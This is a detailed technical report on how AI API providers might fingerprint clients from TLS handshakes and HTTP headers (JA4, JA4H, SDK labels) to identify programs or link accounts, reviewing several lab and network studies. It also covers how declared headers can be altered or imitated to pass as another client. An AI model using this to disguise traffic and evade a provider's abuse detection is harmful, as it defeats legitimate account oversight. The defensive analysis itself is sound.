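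The first fourteen headers are in alphabetical order, with all capital letters before all lowercase ones, as computers normally sort text. Host and Accept-Encoding come last, out of order. Most likely, one piece of code sorted the headers that the program supplied, and another added these two just before sending the request.

Anthropic's Python library creates these labels in a different order. Supermodel Tools' *platform_headers()*, an entry in a third-party index of the library's source code from before version 1.0.0, shows a function that returns six of them in the order language, package version, operating system, architecture, runtime and runtime version. If the HTTP library keeps that order, a server can distinguish the Python library from Claude Code without reading the values, and a Python script imitating Claude Code would have to copy the order as well as the values.

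Claude Code capitalises header names inconsistently, writing `X-Stainless-Arch` but `x-app`, probably because different programmers added the two headers. This difference appears only in HTTP/1.1, since HTTP/2 requires lower-case names. According to Pydantic's documentation, HTTP/2 also moves the contents of Host into the `:authority` pseudo-header and never uses Transfer-Encoding, which HTTP/1.1 clients send when they stream a request body. Turning on HTTP/2 therefore removes some of the header evidence about a customer, but adds an HTTP/2 fingerprint.

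### JA4H on one API request

JA4H, the companion to JA4 for HTTP headers, condenses a request into four parts. Arxignis' *JA4+ Fingerprinting* gives the layout of the first part, JA4H_a. For the Claude Code request it is `po11nn160000`:

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `po` | The first two letters of the method, POST |
| `11` | HTTP/1.1 |
| `n` | No Cookie header |
| `n` | No Referer header, which would hold the address of the page that led to the request |
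| `16` | Sixteen headers, without counting Cookie and Referer |
| `0000` | No Accept-Language header; a browser set to American English would give `enus` |

The second part, JA4H_b, is the first twelve characters of a SHA-256 hash. According to 0xbdb's *Dissecting JA4H for improved Sliver C2 detections*, the hash covers the header names in the order they appear, except Cookie and Referer. For this request the tool would hash the sixteen names listed earlier, joined by commas. The names `x-app` and `X-App` give different hashes unless the tool changes the capitalisation first, so two tools that handle capitalisation differently will produce different hashes for the same request.

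The third part covers the cookie names, and the fourth covers their names and values. An API request has no cookies, so both parts are all zeros. The complete fingerprint is `po11nn160000`, followed by the twelve characters of JA4H_b and then `000000000000` twice.

The cookie parts of JA4H are empty for API calls. On a website, the third part identifies the site or application and the fourth can differ for each visitor. In JA4H_a, nearly every call to a model will have `po`, `nn` and `0000`. The header count varies, but the header list used to compute JA4H_b determines it. Apart from the HTTP version, almost everything JA4H can reveal about an API client is therefore in the twelve characters of JA4H_b.

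The sixteen headers in the published request are probably not the full set. An HTTP/1.1 request with a body normally has a Content-Length or Transfer-Encoding header, and the listing has neither. If the real request had a Content-Length header, the count would be 17 and JA4H_b would differ. A provider should compute the fingerprint from its own traffic rather than from a listing in a blog post.

JA4H also changes when one program makes different kinds of request. eunomia-dev captured a GET request that Claude Code sends to check that the server is reachable. It has only two headers, Host and User-Agent, so its JA4H_a is `ge11nn020000`. The same process sent both requests to the same server through the same TLS library, but their JA4H values have almost nothing in common. Optional features have a smaller effect. The `anthropic-beta` header lists trial features that the client has turned on,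 and without it, a request would have one fewer header and a different hash. To compare two accounts, a provider has to compare requests of the same kind.

### What the official libraries declare

The X-Stainless headers are named after Stainless, a company whose software generates client libraries from an API description. OpenAI credits Stainless in the documentation of its TypeScript library. Anthropic's libraries use the same header names.

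A user debugging calls to OpenAI noticed these headers and asked about them in a forum thread, *System data*. The next table compares the values the user saw with those in the Claude Code request.

| Header | OpenAI's Python library | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| `X-Stainless-Lang` | `python` | `js` |
| `X-Stainless-Package-Version` | `1.12.0` | `0.73.0` |
| `X-Stainless-OS` | `MacOS` | `Linux` |
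| `X-Stainless-Arch` | `arm64` | `x64` |
| `X-Stainless-Runtime` | `CPython` | `node` |
| `X-Stainless-Runtime-Version` | `3.11.7` | `v24.3.0` |

The function in Anthropic's Python library creates the same six. It looks up the operating system, processor type and Python version on the machine running the program, so the customer does not have to enter anything.

OpenAI's Python library adds more labels. A copy of its source code kept by GeneNetwork, a genetics project, includes an `X-Stainless-Async` header, which shows whether the program uses the asynchronous version of the client. It also includes headers that identify the customer's organisation and project, if the programmer has set those values. These two headers are closer to account details than to fingerprints, but they could expose an actor who moves a program to a new account and carelessly leaves the old organisation's identifier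 in the settings.

In February 2025, OpenAI's code change *feat(client): send X-Stainless-Read-Timeout header* (2025) added another label that reports how long the client will wait for data. Claude Code sends a similar header, `X-Stainless-Timeout`, with a value of 600 seconds, which is also the default timeout in OpenAI's Python library. Most of the other labels describe software that thousands of customers have installed, but a timeout can be a number that the programmer chose. If two accounts both use a timeout of 437 seconds, they may well be running the same code. A read timeout of 5 seconds would be much weaker evidence, because programmers may have copied it from an example in OpenAI's documentation.

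The User-Agent repeats some of this information. Both Python libraries have traditionally built it from the name of the client class and the version, as in `OpenAI/Python 1.12.0`. A script that uses HTTPX2 without an SDK sends `python-httpx2` plus the version number by default, according to Pydantic's migration guide. It sends no X-Stainless headers unless its author adds them. The SDK and the script may have the same TLS fingerprint, since the same library makes the connection for both, but their headers differ.

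A single program can also send several User-Agents. Claude Code used `claude-cli/2.1.39 (external, cli)` for requests to the model, `axios/1.8.4` (from Axios, a JavaScript HTTP library) for the reachability check, and `claude-code/2.1.39` for some of its other traffic. A provider that treated each User-Agent as a separate client would count one running process as three clients.

### Labels that are wrong without any deception

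Claude Code's runtime label is Node 24.3.0, but eunomia-dev found that the program was running on Bun 1.3.9. Bun presents a Node version number so that software written for Node will work, and the SDK copies that number into the header. Claude Code's usage reports to Anthropic record that it is running on Bun, but the headers in the published request to the model do not.

Node uses OpenSSL for TLS, while Bun has BoringSSL built in. A provider that expected every request labeled `node` to have an OpenSSL handshake would find a mismatch in Anthropic's own product. Checks for false labels therefore need a list of known exceptions, or they will flag honest customers.

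Containers can also mislead a provider about a developer's computer. A container packages a program with the system software it needs, and most containers use Linux. Python code running in a container on a Mac will therefore usually send `Linux` in the operating system header, which correctly describes the environment Python runs in but not the computer itself.

### What a combination narrows down

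The labels are more useful together than separately. The values in the forum thread show that someone was using a Mac with an Apple processor and exact releases of Python and the SDK. Suppose a provider has 100,000 active accounts, of which one in 50 uses that SDK release, one in 20 that Python release and one in ten that kind of Mac. If the three were independent, about ten accounts would match on all of them (100,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 20 ÷ 10).

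In practice the labels are not independent, because people who set up a computer in the same month tend to get the same software versions, and every copy of a popular container image has identical software. The real group could therefore be several times larger than ten. Even if it were exactly ten, the labels could not show whether one developer or ten held the accounts.

The TLS fingerprint might not narrow the group any further. Someone who knows the Python version and the operating system can often guess the TLS library, so a matching JA4 value mostly confirms what the labels have already shown. The fingerprint adds more when the programmer has changed the TLS settings or when the labels are missing.

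Some combinations of labels are also impossible. Blake Crosley's *Anthropic Python SDK 1.0 Migration* (2026) explains that version 1.0 requires Python 3.10 or later, so a request labelled as version 1.0.0 running on Python 3.9 did not come from a normal installation. Someone may have modified the library, or written the headers by hand and missed the requirement. If two accounts send the same impossible combination, that is stronger evidence of a link than any ordinary set of shared labels, because few people will have made the same mistake independently.

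### Changing the labels and changing the structure

Declared signals are the most detailed evidence in an API request and the easiest to change. A reply in the forum thread shows how to hide the system data from OpenAI by setting `default_headers` when creating the client, with values such as `private` for the processor type. The library adds these headers last, so they replace the defaults, as the source code in GeneNetwork's copy shows.

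Hiding the values may make an account easier to recognise, because thousands of customers send `arm64` but probably very few send `private`. LRZ similarly warns that changing HTTP/2's default values makes a client more unusual. A client would blend in better by sending common values that agree with each other.

Replacing the values also leaves the header names in place. JA4H depends on the names and their order, so it stays the same when `arm64` becomes `private`. Removing the headers changes the fingerprint, but a request with OpenAI's User-Agent and no X-Stainless headers would itself be unusual.

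Structural signals are coarser, because they usually identify a library rather than a Python version or processor type. They also take more work to control. Changing them can be easy, since OpenAI's Python library lets a customer install aiohttp and select it with one argument, and HTTPX2 users can turn on HTTP/2 almost as easily. Matching a particular client is harder. To pass for Claude Code, a Python program would need the same ClientHello as Bun and the same header order and capitalization, and the standard Python libraries have no single setting for that.

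## Laboratory captures of known clients

Most of the defaults described so far come from source code and documentation. In a laboratory capture, researchers run each program themselves and record what arrives at the server, so they know which program made each connection. They can count how often two programs share a fingerprint and how often one program has several.

### Twelve tools on ten websites

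The most detailed recent capture is by Fayolle and colleagues and produced the 21 JA4 values mentioned earlier. The team built ten honeysites, which are websites set up to record bot visits. Each site showed a large clock and a short form, and had a random domain name that people were unlikely to find by accident. One site was open to everyone, and the other nine had defences such as CAPTCHAs or Cloudflare's filters.

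Twelve tools visited these sites. Three were plain HTTP clients: cURL, wget and Scrapy, a Python framework for collecting web pages. Three others (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer) control a browser from a script. The remaining six were AI agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. For comparison, the researchers also visited the sites by hand in Chrome and Firefox. All local software ran on two Linux machines.

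The team started 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026. Cloudflare blocked 61 of them, three OpenClaw visits timed out, and two had no matching network packets. That left 1,383 visits, with 1,358 ClientHellos.

Only eleven of the study's ClientHellos, or 0.8%, came from software resembling an API caller. The three HTTP clients made ten visits each, but Cloudflare blocked twenty of the thirty, leaving ten ClientHellos. The eleventh came from a Python client that OpenClaw used once instead of its browser.

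### How the study scores a fingerprint

A fingerprint characterises a tool well if the tool always has it and no other tool does. The study has a score for each half of this:

- **Intra-score:** the share of the tool's own connections that have the value.
- **Inter-score:** one minus the share of all the other tools' connections that have the value.
- **V-score:** the Intra-score multiplied by the Inter-score.

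The Intra-score, Inter-score and V-score all lie between 0 and 1. For cURL, three of four ClientHellos had the same JA4, so its Intra-score is 0.75. Only one of the 1,354 ClientHellos from other tools had that JA4, so the Inter-score is 1 − 1/1,354, or 0.999. Multiplying the two gives a V-score of 0.75.

A fourth measure, the A-score, adds up the V-scores of all the values a tool produced. It can be high for a tool with several fingerprints, as long as other tools rarely have them. The plain HTTP clients scored as follows:

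| Client | ClientHellos | Most common JA4 | Intra | V | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL 8.15.0-DEV | 4 | `t13d3012h2_1d37bd780c83_882d495ac381` | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| wget 1.21.4 | 4 | `t13d751100_479067518aa3_fb8d5ffd48c1` | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Scrapy 2.14.1 | 2 | `t13d301000_1d37bd780c83_c3976d268853` | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Python client in OpenClaw | 1 | The same as cURL's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

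The overlap between cURL and wget mentioned earlier comes from the fourth ClientHello of each tool. An appendix to the study confirms that the JA4 they shared was Cloudflare's, so each tool's direct connections all had the same JA4. The A-scores of 1.00 are misleading here because they attribute to both tools a fingerprint that belongs to neither.

The JA4 strings of cURL and Scrapy have the same middle part, `1d37bd780c83`, so both tools offered the same thirty ciphers, most likely the defaults of one TLS library. Their extensions differ only in that cURL also sent ALPN and post_handshake_auth, which allows a server to ask for a client certificate after the handshake. wget offered 75 ciphers, far more than any other tool in the study. A provider could easily tell these three programs apart.

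Even two or three captured ClientHellos per tool can be informative, because a client that copies fixed lists from its library should send the same lists every time. Such a small sample is much less informative about rarer behaviour, such as how a long-running program resumes a session.

### A high score with a shared fingerprint

The Python client in OpenClaw has the same JA4 fingerprint as cURL, even though its V-score is 1.00, which normally means that a fingerprint is constant and exclusive.

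The score is high because the Inter-score pools the connections of all the other tools. Only three of the other 1,357 ClientHellos had the shared value, so the Inter-score is 0.998 and the V-score rounds to 1.00. More than 1,300 of those connections came from browsers and browser-based agents, which are easy to tell apart from a Python script, so the overlap barely affects the score.

The same effect inflates cURL's scores. If the researchers had recorded 1,000 connections from that Python client instead of one, all with the same JA4, cURL's Inter-score would have fallen to about 0.58 and its V-score from 0.75 to 0.43, without any change to cURL. Chrome did lose part of its score this way. When a person used it, its most common value had an Intra-score of only 0.45, because Chrome produces several values. Other tools in the study shared that value, which gave it an Inter-score of about 0.84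 and lowered its V-score to 0.38. An API provider receives many calls from a few popular libraries, so its Inter-scores would look more like Chrome's than cURL's.

A stricter score would compare the tool with its closest match instead of the whole pool. On the direct connections, cURL and the Python client both had the shared value every time, so cURL's exclusivity would be zero.

That result depends on a single connection, which the study labels "python-request". However, the shared JA4 contains "h2", and Python's requests library does not use HTTP/2 by default. OpenClaw may have used another Python library with HTTP/2 turned on. It can also run commands on the user's computer, so it may have called cURL. If so, the two records match because they come from the same program, and the study has no evidence about Python.

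A fingerprint that is unique in a small sample can be common elsewhere. Among the tools tested, only BrowserUse's cloud service produced `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`, in more than 240 connections. The PyPI documentation for the Python package ja4plus includes a list of known fingerprints that labels the same value "Chromium Browser". A provider that used the study's table as a lookup list could mistake ordinary browser users for BrowserUse customers.

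### From fingerprints to tool names

Fayolle and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could identify the tool behind a visit. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JA4 alone | 0.454 |
| IP address and network alone | 0.596 |
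| IP and JA4 together | 0.806 |
| Browser fingerprint alone | 0.931 |
| All layers | 0.993 |

The researchers left the plain HTTP clients out of this test because those clients cannot run JavaScript and there were so few samples, so none of these figures measures how well a server can recognise an API client. The browser fingerprint, the layer that contributed most to the results, consists largely of attributes that API traffic lacks, such as screen size. But it also includes HTTP headers, so the 0.806 for IP and JA4 doesn't cover everything an API provider can see.

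JA4 alone was poor at telling the tools apart because many of them run the same browser. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which the classifier identified every time. All 65 of its ClientHellos had the same JA4 value, with 28 ciphers and only 12 extensions, and no other tool shared it.

Adding the IP address helped the classifier distinguish the agents that run in the cloud, since their operators use different networks. ChatGPT Agent's traffic always came through Cloudflare, while BrowserUse and Skyvern mostly used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. With both kinds of evidence, the classifier separated the cloud agents from the other tools without errors. It still confused the local tools with each other, because they shared a network as well as a browser. Customers who run the same Python library on machines rented from the same cloud company would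 be just as hard to separate.

The test was also easier than real use in one respect. The researchers split the data by visit, so the classifier had usually seen the same machines and networks in training. Its accuracy shows how well it recognises these installations on other visits, and it might do worse with the same tool on a computer it hasn't seen.

### A larger dataset with weaker labels

*When Handshakes Tell the Truth* uses far more data, with 227,404 records from JA4DB, a public database that combines captures of known programs with observations from live networks. The researchers trained two models to separate bad bots from benign traffic. The better one, CatBoost, had an F1 score, which balances missed bots against false alarms, of 0.9734. Its AUC was 0.998, meaning it almost always ranked a randomly chosen bot record above a benign one. In a test set of 39,080 records, CatBoost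 missed 201 of 10,043 bots and flagged 336 benign records as bots.

The labels affect whether this means that bots have distinctive handshakes. The researchers removed well-known crawlers such as Googlebot, then labelled each remaining record as a bad bot if its application field contained the word "bot", and as benign otherwise. But the paper also lists the application field among the features given to the models. A model with access to this field could infer the label from it, so its score would be weak evidence of differences in TLS handshakes.

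Two details suggest that the models did not simply derive the label from the application name. The name fully determines the label, so a model that used it well should have made almost no mistakes, but CatBoost made 537. For the other model, XGBoost, the paper names JA4_b, the cipher count and the extension count as the most influential features, and does not mention the application among them. The researchers may have removed the field before training, or the models may have used it only a little. Retraining them without it would settle the question.

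Even with the field removed, the models could score well by memorizing fingerprints. The researchers split the records at random, and the same fingerprint can appear in many records, so copies of it may have ended up in both the training and test data. A fairer test would keep all records with the same JA4 on one side of the split.

The labelling rule also treats records named "curl" or "python-requests" as benign, along with Chrome and Firefox, because their names don't contain "bot". It does the same for a malicious program that uses a browser's name. The models therefore learned to recognise programs that identify themselves as bots, rather than to separate scripts from people.

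The paper's counts of 50,212 bad bots, 148,610 benign records and 32,007 excluded crawlers also add up to 3,425 more than its stated total. The size of the test set suggests that the benign figure is wrong and should be 145,185. The discrepancy hardly affects the scores, but it would confuse anyone trying to reproduce the dataset.

Public collections of fingerprints often have uncertain labels. The *Support FAQ* of Peakhour, a web security company, notes that Salesforce's old JA3 list describes its entries as examples or best guesses. FingerprinTLS, an older collection, keeps more of each handshake, but its labels often lack a capture date or the original packets. A provider that finds "Python" next to a hash in such a list may be unable to check which version of Python produced it, or whether the client was Python at all.

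### The same browser on different hardware

A second capture, *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded more of each ClientHello. Its server decrypted the connections itself and stored the cipher, group and signature algorithm lists along with the JA3, JA4 and HTTP/2 fingerprints. Six AI agents each did the same browsing task 30 times. Most of their JA4 values began with `t13d1516h2` because nearly all the agents ran a version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on.

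The clearest difference was in cipher order. AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT put ChaCha20 first, while Browser Use and Skyvern put AES-128 first. Chromium chooses between these orders based on whether the machine has hardware support for AES. The researchers conclude that the difference probably comes from the computers the agents ran on, not the agents.

This order is one of the few signals in these captures that can separate two installations of the same software. A provider can use it only by recording the original order, which JA4 discards, and it divides installations into just two large groups. Two accounts with different orders probably use different machines, but one actor can easily have both kinds of machine.

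Some agents also had a second fingerprint. About 7% of AutoGen's connections did not have the usual browser value, and roughly half of those offered a list of 31 ciphers that looks more like OpenSSL's. Skyvern sent its HTTP/2 pseudo-headers in the order `a,m,p,s` in 13% of its connections, which no other agent did. The researchers suspect that both agents sometimes send requests through a separate HTTP client, as Claude Code does with Axios for its reachability check.

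A table of known fingerprints can quickly become outdated, as the ChatGPT results show. In February, Fayolle's team saw only the unusual value with 28 ciphers. In the later capture, nearly all of ChatGPT's connections had the same Chromium fingerprint as the other agents. OpenAI may have changed the agent's browser, or the two teams may have tested different versions of the product. Either way, a rule based on the first result would have missed almost all of the later traffic.

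The study's result on header order, which a provider might want to use to fingerprint API clients, needs caution. The researchers found that each agent sent its headers in a different order on almost every request. ChatGPT, for example, produced 209 different orders in 210 page requests. They suggest that the agents rearrange the headers as they reason about the task, but this seems unlikely because the browser writes the headers, not the AI model. The cause may instead be the researchers' server, which they wrote in Go. Go's standard HTTP library does not preserve header order, and a program that reads the headers back gets them in a random sequence. If the server took the order from there, the variation came from Go and not from the agents. An API provider whose edge software is written in Go could make the same mistake and conclude that every call came from a different client.

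### One fingerprint for httpx

For the HTTP library that matters most here, the captures offer a single value. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, recorded a Python httpx client in a testbed for AI agent traffic and obtained this JA3:

`cf712d3b01ab6bfd22ca983b4748ab2f`

A match for this hash in a provider's logs would not necessarily mean that the client was httpx, since other Python programs use the same TLS module. A failed match would be even weaker evidence, because a different version of OpenSSL could change the cipher list and therefore the whole hash. A provider might still search for it because the official Python libraries now use httpx's successor, HTTPX2. The hash can't be compared with the Python record from OpenClaw, since one is a JA3 and the other a JA4.

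Capturing several versions of one library would show how much such a value varies. The browser results suggest that small changes are common. In the honeysite study, Firefox 136 and 147 differed by one extension, as did the Chromium 145 builds supplied with Playwright and Puppeteer. The study used only one version each of cURL, wget and Scrapy, however. Its two Linux machines ran Ubuntu releases that come with different versions of OpenSSL, but the published counts combine their results.

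A useful test for API traffic would be to install the OpenAI and Anthropic libraries on Windows, macOS and several versions of Linux, with a few Python releases on each, and record the versions and complete ClientHello for every combination. If ten combinations produced the same ClientHello, the provider couldn't tell them apart by the handshake, even if their SDK labels differed.

### Different callers, one program

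All these experiments compare programs. To link accounts, a provider needs to know whether traffic differs between two people who use the same program, which is much harder to learn in a laboratory where one team controls all the machines.

The closest evidence comes from the agents that the honeysite researchers ran with more than one AI model. The model determines what the agent does on a page, much as a customer's script determines which API requests it sends, while the networking software stays the same. The counts below show how often two local agents produced each of three JA4 values from the same version of Chrome. The first two values are for QUIC connections, and the third is for TCP.

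| Agent and model | QUIC, new session | QUIC, resumed session | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Opus 4.5 | 24 | 33 | 0 |
| OpenClaw with Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 32 | 0 |
| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | 25 | 40 | 2 |
| Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 35 | 1 |

Changing the model made almost no difference. New sessions accounted for 42% of OpenClaw's connections with Opus and 40% with Sonnet, and for 37% of Claude for Chrome's connections with either model. The two agents are also hard to tell apart, because both use the Chrome installation on the researchers' computers. By the same logic, two customers with identical installations of a Python library should have the same TLS fingerprint, whatever they ask the model to do.

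Real customers may not have identical installations, and a table of tools can't show how often they do. To find out, researchers could ask, say, fifty developers to install the same client library on their own computers and make one call each, then count how many of the 1,225 possible pairs sent the same ClientHello. If nearly all of them did, a match between two accounts would mean very little. If only a few did, the researchers could check whether the pairs that differed also had different versions of Python or OpenSSL, which the SDK labels might already have revealed.

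## Live networks: how many programs share one fingerprint

Lab captures can show that two chosen programs share a fingerprint, but not how many other programs share it. To find that out, researchers need traffic from real users and a way to tell which program made each connection. A network observer can't easily tell, because the ClientHello does not contain the program's name and the User-Agent is encrypted.

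### One company's network, recorded from both ends

Anderson and McGrew, both then at Cisco, got around this in *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020) by combining two sets of records from a large company. The company's computers ran a Cisco program that logged each connection's start time, addresses and ports, and the name of the program that opened it. On the network, the researchers' open-source tool Mercury recorded each ClientHello. Each day they joined the two sets by address, port and time, and dropped pairs whose times differed by more than five seconds. This gave them the program name for more than 50 million TLS sessions a day.

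Between July 2019 and June 2020, they collected over 13 billion sessions from more than 70,000 computers at the company's main site. The sessions came from 22,969 program names but had only 9,312 different fingerprints. Even if every program had only one fingerprint, the average fingerprint would belong to two or three programs. For the 100 most common fingerprints in May 2020, the median number of program names was 24.5, so half of them matched at least 25 programs.

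Programs share a Mercury fingerprint because they use the same TLS library, not because the fingerprint is crude. Mercury keeps the client's order of ciphers and extensions, along with the contents of 21 extensions, including the list of key-exchange groups, which JA4 leaves out. Programs that Mercury cannot separate will therefore usually look the same to JA3 and JA4 as well.

The count of program names understates how many scripts share a fingerprint. The logs record the name of the program that the operating system started, so a Python script normally appears as "python". A hundred employees each running a different Python script would add only one name to the count.

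### Malware lists that matched ordinary software

Anderson and McGrew also tested a public list of 70 JA3 hashes that Abuse.ch, a project that tracks malware, had collected from malicious programs. They worked out the ClientHello behind 68 of them. Of those 68, 59 were more strongly associated with harmless software, such as Internet Explorer, Python and Java, than with malware. Twelve led to a million or more false positives in ten days at one site. Abuse.ch had warned its users that nobody had yet tested the list against known good traffic.

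The researchers ran malware samples on isolated Windows machines. Over 90% of the malicious connections made their handshakes with Schannel, the TLS library that comes with Windows, which Microsoft Office and Internet Explorer also use. When the researchers assigned each fingerprint to the program that most often had it, they detected only 6.8% of the malware's connections.

### How the destination separates programs

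A mail program and a browser may have the same fingerprint, but they connect to different servers. Anderson and McGrew therefore looked up the fingerprint first, to get a list of candidate programs, and then used the connection's destination to choose between them. For each candidate program z they computed a score:

`score(z) = log P(z) + w₁·log P(f₁|z) + w₂·log P(f₂|z) + …`

P(z) is the share of the fingerprint's past sessions that came from program z. Each f is a feature of the destination, such as the server name, and P(f|z) is the share of program z's sessions that had that feature. The method picks the program with the highest score. It is a naive Bayes classifier, called "naive" because it treats the features as independent once the program is known, even though some, such as a server's name and address, are related.

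The weights, w, reflect how much each feature helps identify the program. The full server name has a weight of 0.97, the IP address 0.53, the domain 0.16 and the network that owns the address 0.10. The port's weight is only 0.004 because 99.4% of sessions used the standard port 443. If a program has never visited a destination, the classifier uses a very small probability instead of zero, because a zero would rule the program out.

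Suppose a browser accounts for 90% of a fingerprint's sessions and a backup tool for the other 10%. A new connection goes to a storage server that receives one in 1,000 of the browser's sessions and half of the backup tool's. With the server name as the only feature and natural logarithms, the browser scores log 0.9 + 0.97·log 0.001, or about −6.8, and the backup tool scores log 0.1 + 0.97·log 0.5, or about −3.0. The classifier therefore chooses the backup tool, although the browser would be more likely based on the fingerprint alone.

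Anderson and McGrew trained the classifier on data from May 2020 and tested it on 279 million sessions from the first ten days of June. The F1 scores below are close to the share of sessions it labelled correctly, because each session gets a single label.

| Evidence | Program family | Exact program |
|---|---|---|
| Server name only | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Fingerprint only | 0.895 | 0.886 |
| Fingerprint and server name | 0.994 | 0.965 |
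| Fingerprint and all destination features | 0.994 | 0.965 |

The paper's main result, an F1 score above 0.99, is for program families, where Chrome, Edge and Brave count as one program and all of Microsoft Office as another. Adding the destination removed about 94% of the errors for families and about 69% for exact programs. Many of the remaining errors were mix-ups between programs with very similar code, such as Chrome and the chat program Slack.

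### Every API caller has the same destination

An API provider cannot use this remedy to separate its own callers, because it sees only connections to its own servers. In its records, practically every program has the same server name in all of its sessions. P(f|z) is then 1 for every program, so its logarithm is 0 and only log P(z) remains in the formula. The classifier can only name the most common program for each fingerprint, as in the "fingerprint only" row.

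Most customers of an API connect to the same server name, but a provider might have separate names for different regions or products. Two accounts that both use a little-known name have that in common.

The score of 0.895 for fingerprints alone also overstates how well a provider could identify programs. Cisco's security agent, AMP, made 38% of the test sessions and had a nearly unique fingerprint, so the classifier got almost all of them right. Leaving it out would lower the family score to roughly 0.83. The classifier did much worse on programs that use the operating system's TLS library. Only 38% of the sessions it labelled Safari from the fingerprint alone came from Safari.

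The programs in the data most like API clients are a group of tools that engineers use to control cloud services. In the next table, precision is the share of sessions the classifier attributed to a program that came from that program, and recall is the share of the program's sessions that the classifier identified.

| Program | Sessions | Precision, fingerprint only | Recall, fingerprint only | Precision, with destination | Recall, with destination |
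|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terraform-provider-aws | 81,784 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| docker | 45,412 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| terraform | 7,382 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| kubectl | 5,653 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| helm3 | 690 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| awskinesistap | 425 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first program in the table is the plug-in that Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, uses to call Amazon's cloud APIs. From the fingerprint alone, the classifier identified all of the plug-in's sessions but also mislabeled about 78,000 sessions from other software as the plug-in's. It identified only 6% of the sessions from Terraform itself. All the tools except awskinesistap are written in Go, which has its own TLS library, and this would explain why the classifier confused them. Amazon would have had the same difficulty telling them apart from the handshake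 alone.

An API provider can read the HTTP headers, which Anderson and McGrew could not. If a client is honest, its SDK label or User-Agent distinguishes it from other programs with the same fingerprint, as the destination did for them. When the headers are false, the provider has only the fingerprint and the list of programs that share it.

The figures come from one company with unusual traffic. Two Cisco products, AMP and the meeting software Webex, generated more than half of the test sessions. Only about 0.01% of the data came from Linux, which most rented servers run, and none came from phones. The median of 24.5 programs therefore can't be applied to an AI API. Office computers run thousands of different applications, while API callers mostly use a few languages and libraries. An AI provider might well find that each fingerprint covers fewer program names than Anderson and McGrew found,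 but many more customers.

### New fingerprints every day

Anderson and McGrew were still adding 10 to 20 new fingerprints a day after almost a year of collection, but few sessions had them at first. The ten test days contained 159 fingerprints that were not in the previous month's records, and these appeared in only 8,781 of the 279 million sessions.

Older records left a larger gap. Records from July 2019, eleven months before the June test, lacked 1,238 of the test's fingerprints, which accounted for 33 million sessions, or about 12%. Adding older months to the May records did not help, and it slightly lowered the score for identifying exact programs. A provider that built a table of fingerprints once and never updated it would gradually stop recognising its customers' software.

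When a fingerprint is not in the records, the researchers match it to the closest known one, counting the ciphers and extensions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. This gave the right program family about 90% of the time at the main site but only 79% at a second site of the same company, mostly because some programs there had never run at the main site.

### Android apps and the system library

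Phones provide older evidence that shared libraries cause most collisions. *Studying TLS Usage in Android Apps* (Razaghpanah, Akhavan Niaki et al., 2017) examined the handshakes of 7,258 apps. More than 5,000 volunteers had installed Lumen, the team's traffic-monitoring app, which can identify the app that opens each connection. Lumen collected well over a million handshakes between November 2015 and June 2017.

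The researchers used the ordered list of ciphers as the fingerprint. They recorded the default lists of Android's own TLS library and of two alternatives, OpenSSL and GnuTLS, then looked for those lists in the volunteers' traffic. They counted each version of an app separately. About 84% of app versions sent Android's default list, 2.3% sent an OpenSSL default list, and 13% matched none of the recorded lists.

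Each Android release the team tested had its own default list, so for most apps the fingerprint identified the Android version and gave no information about the app. A game and a banking app on the same phone would share a fingerprint, and either app's fingerprint would differ between an old phone and a new one. API clients behave similarly when they use the TLS library that comes with Python or a Linux release.

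The apps with their own lists came mostly from large companies. Twitter, Dropbox, Spotify and Uber each had a distinctive one, and Facebook had removed weak ciphers from OpenSSL's defaults. Twitter's app sent the default list until September 2016. After that it sent its own list to Twitter's servers but still sent the default list to outside analytics services, which would have seen no change.

The real overlap may be smaller than the study reports, because the researchers compared only ciphers. Two apps with the same ciphers can send different extensions, and JA3 or JA4 would then give them different fingerprints. The study also predates TLS 1.3 and covers volunteers' phones, not servers.

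Apple's software overlapped in the same way. In *Hunting SSL/TLS clients using JA3*, Verhoef (2018) found four User-Agents that shared one JA3 value, and all four named Safari. Three were ordinary browser strings, one from a Mac and two from different iOS releases. The fourth also named CFNetwork, Apple's general networking library.

### Bots on a hundred empty websites

*Good Bot, Bad Bot*, by Li, Amin Azad and colleagues, examines traffic recorded in 2020 that came from fewer phones and office computers and far more scripts. The researchers set up 100 honeysites on new domain names, did not advertise them, and logged every visit from January to August. No person had a reason to visit, so they could treat every visitor as a bot.

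About 44,000 addresses made 10.2 million encrypted requests, which had 558 distinct fingerprints. Fourteen tools made 97% of the requests and had 113 fingerprints between them. The table lists the tools that resemble API clients.

| Client | Fingerprints | Addresses | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go's HTTP client | 28 | 15,862 | 8,708,876 |
| wget or Perl's libwww | 17 | 6,102 | 120,423 |
| curl, including its Python version | 26 | 3,942 | 80,374 |
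| Python's urllib | 8 | 2,858 | 22,885 |
| Python's requests | 11 | 1,063 | 754,711 |
| Java 1.8 | 8 | 308 | 1,710 |

Go's client made 86% of the encrypted requests, from more than a third of the addresses. On average, each of its 28 fingerprints came from over 550 addresses. The table does not show how many people shared a fingerprint, because one attacker can rent hundreds of machines with different addresses. The number of requests is an even poorer measure of that, because a few busy attackers can dominate it. One group of bots made 18% of all requests to the honeysites, encrypted or not, in about three weeks.

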